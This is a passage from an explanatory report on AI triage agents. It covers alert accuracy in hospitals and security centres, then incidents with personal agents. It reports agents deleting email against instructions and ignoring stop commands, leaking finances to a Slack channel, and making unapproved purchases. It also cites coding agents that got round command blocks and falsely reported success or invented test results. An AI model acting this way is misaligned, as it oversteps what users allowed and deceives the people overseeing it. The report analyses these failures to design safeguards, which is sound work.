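Cerebral's staff also kept reading messages the software did not flag, so a message it missed stayed in the ordinary queue, where someone would see it later. If Petrie's agent had worked this way, she would have seen the school bulletin a few hours late instead of missing it entirely.

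### Faster replies and uncounted misses

Other health systems report that sorting messages saves time. *Developing artificial intelligence to help prioritise patient portal messages* reports that the median time to read a high-acuity message outside office hours fell from 66 to 22 minutes at NYU Langone Health in New York. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that a Permanente medical group in Southern California answered messages nearly 17 hours sooner with software that was 81% accurate. Cheng (2025), in *Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management*, summarises a comparison in which staff responded sooner and finished conversations faster when software had labelled the messages. DIHI (2026), a health innovation institute at Duke University, says turnaround there fell from about three days to one, but it was only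 beginning a formal evaluation in February.

These results don't show how many urgent messages the software missed. An accuracy of 81% is hard to interpret when urgent messages are rare, because software that never flagged anything could score higher. NYU's reading times would also exclude urgent messages that the software missed if the hospital counted only those it had marked as high-acuity.

Kaiser Permanente's system in Northern California is much larger. It learned from about 20,000 messages that staff had labelled, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, and researchers then examined 4.7 million messages from five months of 2023. A regional team handled more than 1.5 million of these so that doctors didn't have to, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente uses AI to redirect 'simple' patient messages from physician inboxes*. If the software wrongly sent even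 one in 1,000 of those messages to the team, patients would have depended on the team to notice about 1,500 errors.

Sorting messages by urgency can also delay an urgent one. If software ranks it as routine, newer messages keep going ahead of it, and it can wait longer than it would in a first-come queue. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), which proposes sorting an inbox by repeatedly asking a model which of two messages is more urgent, warns about this and suggests raising a message's rank as it waits. Some health systems require a response within 72 hours regardless of urgency. A triage agent could follow a similar rule and show its user the oldest items it had set aside, however it had ranked them.

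Researchers can compare triage decisions with later medical records to learn what happened to patients whom triage missed. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* for 98,946 calls to England's NHS 111 line, where people assess callers with help from software. They checked whether each caller went to an emergency department or entered hospital within 24 hours. This method can reveal misses that nobody complained about, but it is imperfect because some callers go to hospital needlessly and others stay at home when they should have gone.

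### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and can trigger an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, but for some years there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

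Many of the patients the model did catch were already receiving treatment. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays in which it raised an alert. An alert has little value when staff already know about the problem, so recall alone would have made the model look more useful than it was. Similarly, Petrie gains nothing if her agent alerts her to a contract she is already reading.

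Epic had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis using billing codes. The Michigan researchers considered that definition imprecise and not meaningful to patients, though they didn't call Epic's analysis wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A good alert would help most in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, but a later study found that the model did worse there, as the university's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports.

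Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and two studies published in 2026 tested it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. The study compared the two versions at thresholds that gave both a recall of 60%. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the unadjusted model at three hospitals near Boston.

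| Study | Model | Hospital stays | Recall | Precision, counting each stay once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First version | 38,455 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | First version | 227,091 | Set at 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second version | 227,091 | Set at 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Second version | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version roughly doubles the precision at the same recall, but most of its alerts are still false. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

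The four health systems needed very different thresholds to reach 60% recall. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, the threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases with no obvious sign of a problem. Individual inboxes probably differ at least as much as hospitals do, so a single default threshold will suit some users badly.

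### Repeated alerts and muting

A precision of 14.5% means about six false alarms for every correct one, which a ward might tolerate. Staff see more false alarms than that because the model scores each patient every 15 minutes and can alert them about the same person many times. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues later found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

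Wong and colleagues recommend muting the model for a while after it raises an alert about a patient. They calculate that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of those left would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the chance that the model ranked a patient about to develop sepsis above one who wasn't fell from 62% to 53%, which is barely better than guessing. They think early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, triggered pauses that blocked alerts closer to its onset.

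A triage agent could make the same mistake with a conversation. If Petrie dismissed an alert about a contract on Monday and the agent muted the thread for a week, she wouldn't hear that the client had moved the deadline to Thursday. The agent would be safer if it muted repeated alerts about the same fact but still raised a new date, amount or demand. This is harder to build than a timer because the agent has to recognise what has changed.

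Even hospital records don't reveal every miss. In these studies, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a sample for testing and gave antibiotics. If both the software and the staff overlooked a patient's sepsis, that patient would not count as a miss. The four-site study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. If Michigan's excluded cases counted as misses, recall there would fall from 60% to about 42%, though staff had usually begun to suspect infection in those patients.

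These studies measured how well the model predicts sepsis. They did not test whether the alert saved lives, which also requires someone to act on it.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospitals also use software to warn prescribers about dangerous combinations of drugs, allergies and doses. Research cited in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that would have prevented harm.

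A high override rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, comes at the wrong moment or doesn't apply to the patient. The review recommends looking at how many alerts staff receive, how quickly they respond, why they override and what happens to patients afterwards.

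*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but the rate was 60% for patients on record as having had such a painkiller before and only 4% for everyone else. Prescribers were evidently reading the warnings and using what they knew about the patient, though they may have been too confident, since a patient can tolerate a drug once and suffer later.

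An agent that learned only from the overall rate might send fewer warnings about all patients, including those for whom prescribers nearly always accepted the advice. Petrie might dismiss alerts about one supplier's invoices because she pays him by standing order, and her agent could make a similar mistake by inferring that she doesn't care about invoices in general.

Some false alarms come from faulty rules rather than poor predictions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asks hospital doctors to verify a patient's usual medicines. The alert appears if the doctor opens the form before the pharmacist has finished, so the doctor can't usefully respond, and changing a threshold wouldn't fix the problem.

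The number of alerts seems to matter too. In British hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift said they were less vigilant and overrode alerts more often than those who received fewer than ten, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026). But the nurses with more alerts may also have had busier wards or sicker patients, and the study relied partly on self-reports.

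Hospitals can remove many of their alerts, but they need to check that the clinically significant ones remain. The review of shared decision support describes a large medical centre whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them. Nearly four of the original 48 alerts were significant, and neither the lower volume nor the staff's greater acceptance would show that those four were among the 12 that remained.

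Other approaches include interrupting people only for severe warnings, asking them to justify overrides, and letting software learn which alerts each prescriber ignores. The review that cites the British nurses reports that each has proved feasible at single hospitals. Software that learns from ignored alerts has the same weakness as an agent that learns from clicks.

### Security alerts

A company's security operations centre is the team that watches its network for intruders. Software alerts the team's analysts to unusual logins, downloads and programs, and they decide which alerts to investigate. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes using several cooperating AI agents for this work, says a centre often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites the theft of data from the American retailer Target as a case in which critical alerts got lost among the rest.

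*CORTEX* also cites industry reports that 40–45% of alerts are false positives, but says only a small fraction of alerts indicate real threats. Both statements can be true if many alerts correctly report something unusual but harmless, such as an employee logging in from abroad. The percentage therefore greatly understates how much of the day analysts spend on alerts that don't matter. Many of these reports come from security companies, which have an interest in making the problem look large.

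*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a more careful test, though not a field study. The researchers replayed realistic data through a working security-monitoring system and made AI agents look up the evidence themselves. The data contained 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network during a four-day attack. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent, including letting it search repeatedly for evidence, running several investigations of the same alert, and asking it to review its own work. Each missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack.

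The agents would not necessarily have missed 40% of attacks, because an intruder who moves through a network for four days sets off many alerts, and an analyst who investigates one of them properly may find the rest. But an agent that dismisses the early alerts gives the intruder more time, and an attack that sets off only one or two alerts could go undetected.

The researchers then built their own system, AIDA. One component makes a decision about each alert, a second challenges that decision, and a third judges between them using the evidence. If the evidence is too thin, the third component triggers another round of investigation. AIDA kept its misses to 3.1% of the attack alerts, partly by sending 18.4% of all alerts (about 230 in this test) to human analysts. At that rate, a centre with 10,000 alerts a day would have to review 1,840 of them, which would take about 61 hours at two minutes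 each.

AIDA's figure needs confirmation, because the researchers tested their own system on the same attack that had exposed the other systems' weaknesses. A different attack might expose weaknesses in AIDA. The comparison is still a reason to be wary of agents that check their own work. When an agent has closed a case for lack of evidence, asking it to review its reasoning may not help, because it still lacks that evidence. Rethinking the school bulletin's subject line would not have been enough for Petrie's agent, which needed to open the bulletin and read the third paragraph.

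### Reminders in the office

From 2020 to 2023, Microsoft offered a mild form of triage by sending Outlook email users a daily briefing that listed promises and requests found in their messages. For *AI-Powered Reminders for Collaborative Tasks*, Morrison, Iqbal and Horvitz (2023) interviewed 11 Microsoft employees about the briefing and surveyed another 45. Horvitz had worked out the theory of alert thresholds in the 1990s.

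Asked why the briefing was or wasn't valuable, 16 of the 45 respondents mentioned reminders, often of things they had forgotten. Twelve complained of inaccurate or outdated information, and nine said it covered things they already knew or had already done. These numbers are small, and the respondents worked for the company that made the product, as did two of the three researchers. The researchers also couldn't interview anyone who had stopped using the briefing. The results indicate what people liked and disliked, but they don't measure how often the briefing was right.

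When the survey asked what people tend to forget, eleven of the 45 mentioned tasks that weren't urgent or important, ten mentioned one-off tasks and meetings, and eight mentioned tasks that needed little effort. A triage agent that raises only the most urgent items will therefore mostly tell people about things they would have remembered. Horvitz himself was invited to submit research to a conference, replied that he would think about it, and then forgot because it hadn't seemed important at the time. The briefing reminded him before the deadline, and the paper he submitted won an award. To catch such items, an agent would have to estimate how likely its user is to forget something as well as how much it matters.

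One employee kept the briefing open on screen all day and had started putting tasks in the body of emails so that the software would find them. That probably improved the software's recall, but only for messages from people who knew how it worked. Petrie's clients won't write their emails to suit her agent. Another employee treated the briefing as "almost like a fail-safe", which is reasonable if the employee still checks the inbox as usual but dangerous otherwise. Morrison and colleagues didn't count the promises that the briefing left out, so this employee had no way to know how often it missed one.

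In *Beyond the hype*, Ekandjo studied workers in New Zealand who used Microsoft Viva Insights, which analyses people's working habits and makes suggestions. She interviewed people in government, technology, education and finance, and asked them to keep journals. Some called the software a "safety net" and said it helped them set priorities. Others found that looking after it had become another task.

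Viva Insights' main fault was that it didn't account for how its users worked. It regularly blocked out "focus time" for John, a software developer, who said he couldn't turn off his notifications because he spent so much of his day working with others. Kyle, a manager, never had two free hours, and when he shut down his email, people came to his desk. Viva Insights doesn't sort messages, but a triage agent that held messages back to protect the same focus time would delay ones that John needed immediately.

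Workers also worried about who could see their data. When the software asked them to record their mood, some hesitated to choose a frowning face in case someone was judging them. People who distrust an agent this way may withhold access to their accounts or give misleading answers, and the agent would then miss more. The concern is stronger with an employer's software than with an agent Petrie chose herself, though she might also wonder what data the company keeps.

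### Who finds out about a miss

A miss does less harm if someone finds it quickly and has both the duty and the means to fix it. The table compares the settings on this point. The comparison is a judgement based on how each setting works, because none of these studies measured this directly.

| Setting | Who usually discovers a miss | How soon | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | Staff reading the rest of the queue, or the patient | Hours or days | The clinic |
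| Sepsis alerts | Staff at the bedside | Usually hours | The hospital |
| Security alerts | An investigator, often after some damage | Days or months, or never | The security team and its employer |
| Office reminders | A colleague who is still waiting | Usually by the deadline | The person who made the promise |
| A personal agent | The user, often by chance | At any time, or never | The user |

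In the two hospital settings, other people see the same patient for their own reasons, so a nurse can notice a fever even if the sepsis model hasn't raised an alert. In security, the intruder is trying to avoid detection. In an office, the sender of a missed message will often write again. Petrie's agent has no colleague to notice what it misses, and many senders, such as a school with 400 families, won't check whether she has read their message.

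Hospitals and security teams also employ people to check whether alerts work. They can change an alert's threshold, complain to the supplier or replace it. Petrie can switch to another agent, but she would first have to know that hers was missing things. When she misses a client's deadline, the client will blame her, and saying that her agent didn't tell her won't be a much better excuse than saying she didn't read the email.

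### What could work for a single user

The Boston hospitals ran Epic's second version in silent mode, like the shadow mode that Bui and Evangelopoulos propose. A new triage agent could do the same for a month, recording what it would have raised while its user kept reading everything. If Petrie received 120 urgent messages in that month and the agent would have raised 114, its true recall would probably be between 89% and 98%. Reading 300 of the messages it had set aside would give her a much less precise estimate. She would read no more during the month than she does now, but she would have to mark which messages turned out to be urgent.

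The test has the same weakness as the sepsis studies, because it counts only what somebody noticed. Petrie had stopped reading the school bulletins before she had an agent. In silent mode, the agent would have dropped the bulletin about the boiler and she would have skipped it too, so nobody would have recorded a miss. She could catch some of these misses by reading a few randomly chosen messages more carefully than usual during the month.

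A company could check whether a new model missed more urgent messages than the old one, and for which kinds of user, by combining results from many users. One inbox contains too few urgent messages for that comparison. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' later study each analysed their own patients and pooled only the results, so no patient's data left its site. A company could similarly compute recall for each volunteer's inbox on the volunteer's own device and collect only the totals.

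Petrie also has a modest substitute for hospital records. People who don't get an answer often write again, using phrases such as "second reminder", "following up" or "your payment is overdue". Software separate from the agent could search for these phrases, find the original message and check whether the agent had raised it. This would work like Sexton and colleagues' comparison of NHS calls with later hospital visits. It would find missed messages some days late, but often in time to fix the problem. It wouldn't catch a missed message about the trip with ten places, because the school has no reason to chase parents who didn't reply.

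## Incident reports and the value of audit logs

Researchers can check a hospital's alerts against its patients' later records, but outsiders have no comparable records for personal agents. Most evidence about these agents' failures in real inboxes therefore comes from users who posted about them or spoke to journalists. Unlike the simulations, these accounts involve real mail, money and colleagues, but the users rarely had a full record of what the agent did.

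### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot, in which the agent calls one of its commands the "nuclear option". The command was meant to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

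Reports differ on how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. The second version is more likely, because the command excluded recent mail and the messages on the list. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

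Yue blamed context compaction, in which software replaces the older part of an agent's working history with a summary when the history grows too long. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and for an agent that text includes the user's instructions, the emails it has read and the results of its commands. A thousand emails of 300 words each come to 300,000 words, which is more than many models can hold. The agent continues from the summary, which can easily preserve the goal of clearing out the inbox but omit a condition that the user mentioned once at the start. The agent then has no instruction to wait, and the user gets no warning that the condition is missing.

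She had tested the same workflow for weeks on a "toy" inbox, where it worked. Only the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, so more testing on the toy inbox would not have revealed the problem. Before trusting an agent with ten years of mail, a user would need to test it on a copy of about that size.

Yue's explanation is plausible, but she didn't publish a log that would confirm it. Her safeguard was weak either way, because her request for human confirmation was only an instruction that the model had to keep in its context and follow. An approval card like Claude Duet's would have appeared even after the model lost that instruction. OpenClaw could also have added the instruction back after every compaction. The best safeguard would have been to give the agent no permission to delete, since it only needed to read her mail to make suggestions.

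### Stopping an agent that is already running

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened and tried to stop them from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini.

Her stop messages went through the same chat as her other instructions, so they could work only if the software delivered them while the agent was busy and the model then obeyed them. The screenshot doesn't show which step failed. A proper stop control would shut down the program or cancel its access to the mailbox, without depending on either step. Joan Petrie couldn't run to her agent's computer, because commercial agents mostly work in the provider's cloud. She would need a stop button that acts outside the model, or she could withdraw the agent's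 access in her email account's settings. She should learn where those settings are before she needs them.

Even a good stop button works only if somebody is watching the agent. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw in late January to send himself a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Boyd later patched the code himself. In Bengaluru, a customer asked Faff, an assistant service on WhatsApp, to book a delivery. Faff called the courier every minute, and the courier begged the customer to stop the calls, Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* reports.

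A fixed hourly limit on messages or calls would have contained both problems without anyone diagnosing them. Yue's agent could have had a similar limit, such as having to stop and ask after 20 deletions. This would sometimes interrupt a legitimate clear-out, but the user would only have to answer one question.

### Bank balances in a company Slack channel

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, had used Grok Bot since August without trouble. One of his agents, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and another, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack. In a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint in October 2026, he says an employee told him that Personal CFO had posted his finances to a team channel. The post included his checking and savings balances, the costs of building work on a house, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance.

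Mac had taken sensible precautions. He had given the agent read-only access, which prevented it from moving his money but didn't limit where it could send what it had read. He also thought he had separated his personal and work agents, yet the personal one could evidently reach the company's Slack. Mac said the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". The Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem, but he didn't say how.

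This leak did not require an attacker. The agent had private data and a way to send it to other people. Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to have both, since they are only two of its three properties, so an agent that followed the rule could have leaked data the same way.

A list of permitted destinations would have worked better, provided the software identified each channel by its unique code rather than its name. If Personal CFO had been able to send messages only to Mac, misreading his instruction would not have revealed to his employees what he pays for car insurance.

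### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Companies can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from using it. In early 2026, Copilot's chat summarised such emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the problem was spotted on 21 January. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and later sent a configuration update to customers worldwide.

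Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". This is probably accurate, since the user had written the affected emails, but it only addresses who could see the information. The companies had decided that Copilot shouldn't process certain messages, and it processed them. That makes it a leak, although a much milder one than EchoLeak could have caused. It could have led to a more serious leak than this one if someone had asked Copilot for a project summary and sent it to the whole team without realising that one sentence came from a confidential draft.

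Better rules outside the model would have helped in the other incidents, but here such a rule already existed and ordinary software failed to apply it. A company could test for this by putting a labelled email containing an invented phrase in every folder and asking Copilot about the phrase after each update. The test would take a few minutes, and the email in Drafts would have exposed this fault.

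### Instinct's purchases and stored emails

Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, works through a phone's messaging app. Annica Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct to show her alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She told the Wall Street Journal that she never approved it, but she received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order.

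Benning's explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for anything bought with a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the designers tied the check to a payment method when it should have covered every purchase. They could make the same mistake with gift cards, loyalty points or free trials that later start charging. Petrie should also ask whether her agent requires approval for "sending email" or for sending anything to anyone, since a calendar invitation can carry a message too.

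Instinct also booked Benning a table at a New York restaurant, even though it had information that she had other plans that night. The restaurant charged a no-show fee of $50 a head but waived it when she had the agent ask. A booking may cost nothing when it is made, so a check on payments alone could miss this mistake as well.

Two further cases concern email. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public register, lists a report that Instinct sent an email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, without her approval. In the other case, Instinct summarised some emails belonging to Claire Vo, founder of an AI product company, three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account.

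The registers disagree about what happened to Vo. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) reports that Instinct had kept copies of her emails for later searches, that the last copy dated from before she disconnected it, and that nobody had confirmed continued access to her Gmail. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), whose text is marked as AI-generated, reports that Instinct continued to access inboxes after users revoked its permission. If Instinct could still get into Gmail, Google's permission system had failed and disconnecting the app would be useless. If it had only kept copies, disconnecting worked, but Vo also had to get the copies deleted. The AI Incident Database's version is more specific and fits how such connections usually work.

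### False reports that somebody could check

In December 2024, an AI feature on Apple's iPhones combined several BBC News notifications into one that included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple released a software update that suspended these summaries for news and entertainment apps.

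This incident is closer to triage than most of the others, because the feature shortened incoming messages so that people could decide what to read. The alert appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had reason to trust it and the BBC had reason to complain. No publisher would check a summary of Petrie's private mail. If her agent shortened "we can't accept the price unless you start in May" to "client accepts the price", the client wouldn't see the summary and Petrie might not open the email.

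Shalini Dinesh, a parent in Austin, caught a smaller false report. She used Meta's Muse to organise her son's 13th birthday party, and it handled the release forms, allergies and party bags. But it merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest on its list of replies. Dinesh noticed because she knew the children, and she would have had more trouble with a list of 200 names from a conference.

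### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its work.

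They traced the causes to the model, the software around it and the user. A report can have more than one cause, so the numbers below add up to more than 290. The last column gives a comparable failure in an inbox.

| Cause | Reports | What it might look like in an inbox |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 | Deleting messages when asked to archive them |
| The model ignored an instruction | 38 | Sending a reply that the user wanted only as a draft |
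| Compaction removed an instruction | 28 | Yue's deleted emails |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Forwarding a contract because a stranger's email asks for it |
| Safeguards in the software failed | 147 | A store-credit purchase that needs no approval |
| Fixed policies didn't suit the task | 130 | Permission to email anyone, because a shorter list got in the way |
| Actions went ahead without a prompt | 80 | A user who has switched off approval requests |
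| The approval request was uninformative | 31 | "Send reply to lawyer" |

Compaction played a part in nearly a tenth of the reports, so Yue's case wasn't isolated. Zhong and colleagues argue that a better model alone can't solve this, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has. But a model that wrote better summaries would surely lose fewer instructions. Reminding the model of its instructions after every compaction would solve only part of the problem, because more reports involve instructions it ignored than instructions it lost.

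The failures of coding tools are relevant to the design of email agents. Many coding tools block dangerous commands by looking for particular words. If a tool forbids the usual command for deleting a file, the agent can delete it with another command or a few lines of Python. Instinct's approval link seems to have had the same defect, because it covered one way of paying and the agent used another. The designers would have done better to control the result, such as the deletion of a file or the completion of a purchase.

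Of the 207 reports that described harm or an attack, 44% involved overwriting or altering files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases ended in permanent loss, 29% took a lot of effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair.

These percentages don't carry over directly to email, where mistakes are harder to undo. Coding agents also read fewer messages from strangers than triage agents do, so prompt injection might cause a larger share of inbox failures than the study's 21 in 290. The largest difference is that the study covers only harmful things agents did to files, so it wouldn't count an agent's failure to mention a school closure.

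### Why an agent's own account is not a record

After some of these incidents, the agent explained its mistake. Grok Bot told Mac, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period." The explanation may be right, but it came from the same system that had just confused two channels, and Mac had no independent way to check it.

In the file study, where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and apologised in 21%. In one case it reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In the remaining 11%, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results or data recovery steps that didn't work. Zhong and colleagues call this lying. A language model can produce such an account without intending to deceive, because reports of success usually follow finished tasks, but the user is misled either way.

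An audit log should therefore come from the software that connects the agent to the mailbox, because that software handles every request to read, label, send or delete. The next table shows what such a log might contain for three of the failures in Petrie's day.

| Item | What the agent reported | What the log recorded | What Petrie could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bulletin | Nothing | Agent opened the message at 10:00 and set it aside as routine | The agent's decision, if she sees it before noon |
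| Reply to the lawyer | "Sent" | Agent saved a draft, and the mail server sent nothing | Everything, since she can edit, send or delete the draft |
| Stranger's enquiry | Nothing | Agent sent the contract to a new address, then deleted the enquiry | The deletion, but not the leak |

The second row is the easiest to use because software could detect the mismatch and warn Petrie at once, without her having to read the log. The third row would let her warn the client and keep the stranger's email as evidence.

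The first row exists only if the log covers items the agent set aside. Many logs record only actions, so they would have no entry for the bulletin. With a fuller log, Petrie would still learn of the miss only when the school rings, but could then check whether the agent had ever read the third paragraph and search for everything else it had dropped for the same reason. The logged list of set-aside items would also supply the messages for an elusion test.

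In the contract case, the log should record whether the agent opened the attachment. If it did, it misjudged the deadline. If it didn't, the remedy is to make it open attachments, because better judgement of urgency wouldn't have helped. The log should also keep the instructions in force before and after each compaction. Software could then have detected that Yue's order to wait was missing and paused the agent before it deleted anything.

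### Keeping the log away from the agent

An agent that can change its log can destroy the evidence of its own mistakes, whether by accident or because an attacker told it to. Programmers face this problem with Git, which most of them use to keep earlier versions of their work. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git stores its history in an ordinary folder, which a coding agent can overwrite or delete along with the rest of the project. Git also doesn't save files that the user has told it to ignore, which often include sensitive ones.

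A log outside the agent can still have gaps. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Copilot could summarise a company's file without leaving the usual entry in the audit log if the user simply asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault, but companies couldn't recover entries that Copilot had never made. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have read documents this way, and an investigator who trusted the log would have concluded that nobody had opened them.

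A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Companies could test their logs much as they would test confidentiality labels, by asking the agent to read a few known files in different ways and checking that the log records each read. Petrie could run a smaller test by comparing the number of messages her mailbox received on a given day with the number in the log. If 200 arrived and the log lists 170, the agent either didn't read the other 30 or read them without logging them.

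### Undoing what an agent has done

A log of an agent's changes can also help reverse them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a software layer between a coding agent and the computer's files. The agent appears to edit and delete files as usual, but YoloFS holds the changes separately until the user accepts them. Only the user can accept or discard the changes as a whole. YoloFS also records the previous state of everything the agent alters in an append-only journal. It saves a snapshot after each command so that the agent can return to an earlier point.

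Snapshots help because small errors accumulate over a long task. Shyamal Anadkat, who used to work at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors were independent, the system would complete all 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. An agent that notices a mistake at the fourth step and goes back to the third has a much better chance of finishing the task correctly.

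Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent saw the changes as part of the job, but the changes still needed the user's approval and hadn't affected the original files. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and asked the user fewer questions. Eleven tasks are too few to establish how often agents catch their own errors, and the researchers were testing their own software. Requiring approval before changing the original files is the more convincing protection, because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing the damage.

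Much of this could work for email. The software could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, move deleted mail to a folder the agent can't empty, and record each message's labels before the agent changes them. One button could then reverse everything the agent did that afternoon. Yue would have had her inbox restored to how she left it, instead of having to search the trash for hundreds of messages mixed with ones she had deleted herself.

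Undo in an inbox can't take back information that someone has already read, so leaks still have to be prevented beforehand. It also can't make up for a delay. Petrie could restore the school bulletin to the top of her inbox with one tap at a quarter past twelve, but her son would already be waiting outside the school.

### The privacy and legal costs of a log

At 200 items a day, a log with one line per item would reach 73,000 lines in a year. Even if it left out the text of the messages, anyone who stole it could easily look up who wrote to Petrie, when, and how her agent labeled each message's subject. A line such as "set aside: client's divorce, not urgent" reveals the fact she would most want to protect.

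Arnold & Porter warn that an agent's records also create a new source of documents for discovery, the process in American lawsuits that lets each side demand relevant documents from the other. If an agent sends one work email and one personal email, each stays in its own account, but the agent's record of both is in a third place. A morning briefing that ranks a client's deadline beside a child's doctor's appointment is also a new document, and disclosing the deadline may reveal the appointment. The ranking might also serve as evidence of what the person knew and considered important that day.

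Records of approval requests are among the most revealing because they show what the user was told, what they authorised and when. Such a record could help Petrie if her agent had misled her about the lawyer's changes, but it would hurt her if the request had been clear and she had approved it without reading it.

Deleting old entries reduces the risk, but a court can forbid it. In May 2025 an American magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect 31 documents a defendant had made with a consumer AI tool. The judge also held that the defendant had given up the privilege over his lawyers' advice by entering it into the tool. The law firm Arnold & Porter says nobody has tested whether the same applies when an agent reads a lawyer's email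 during routine triage. The ruling relied heavily on the tool's consumer terms, and most personal agents have consumer terms too.

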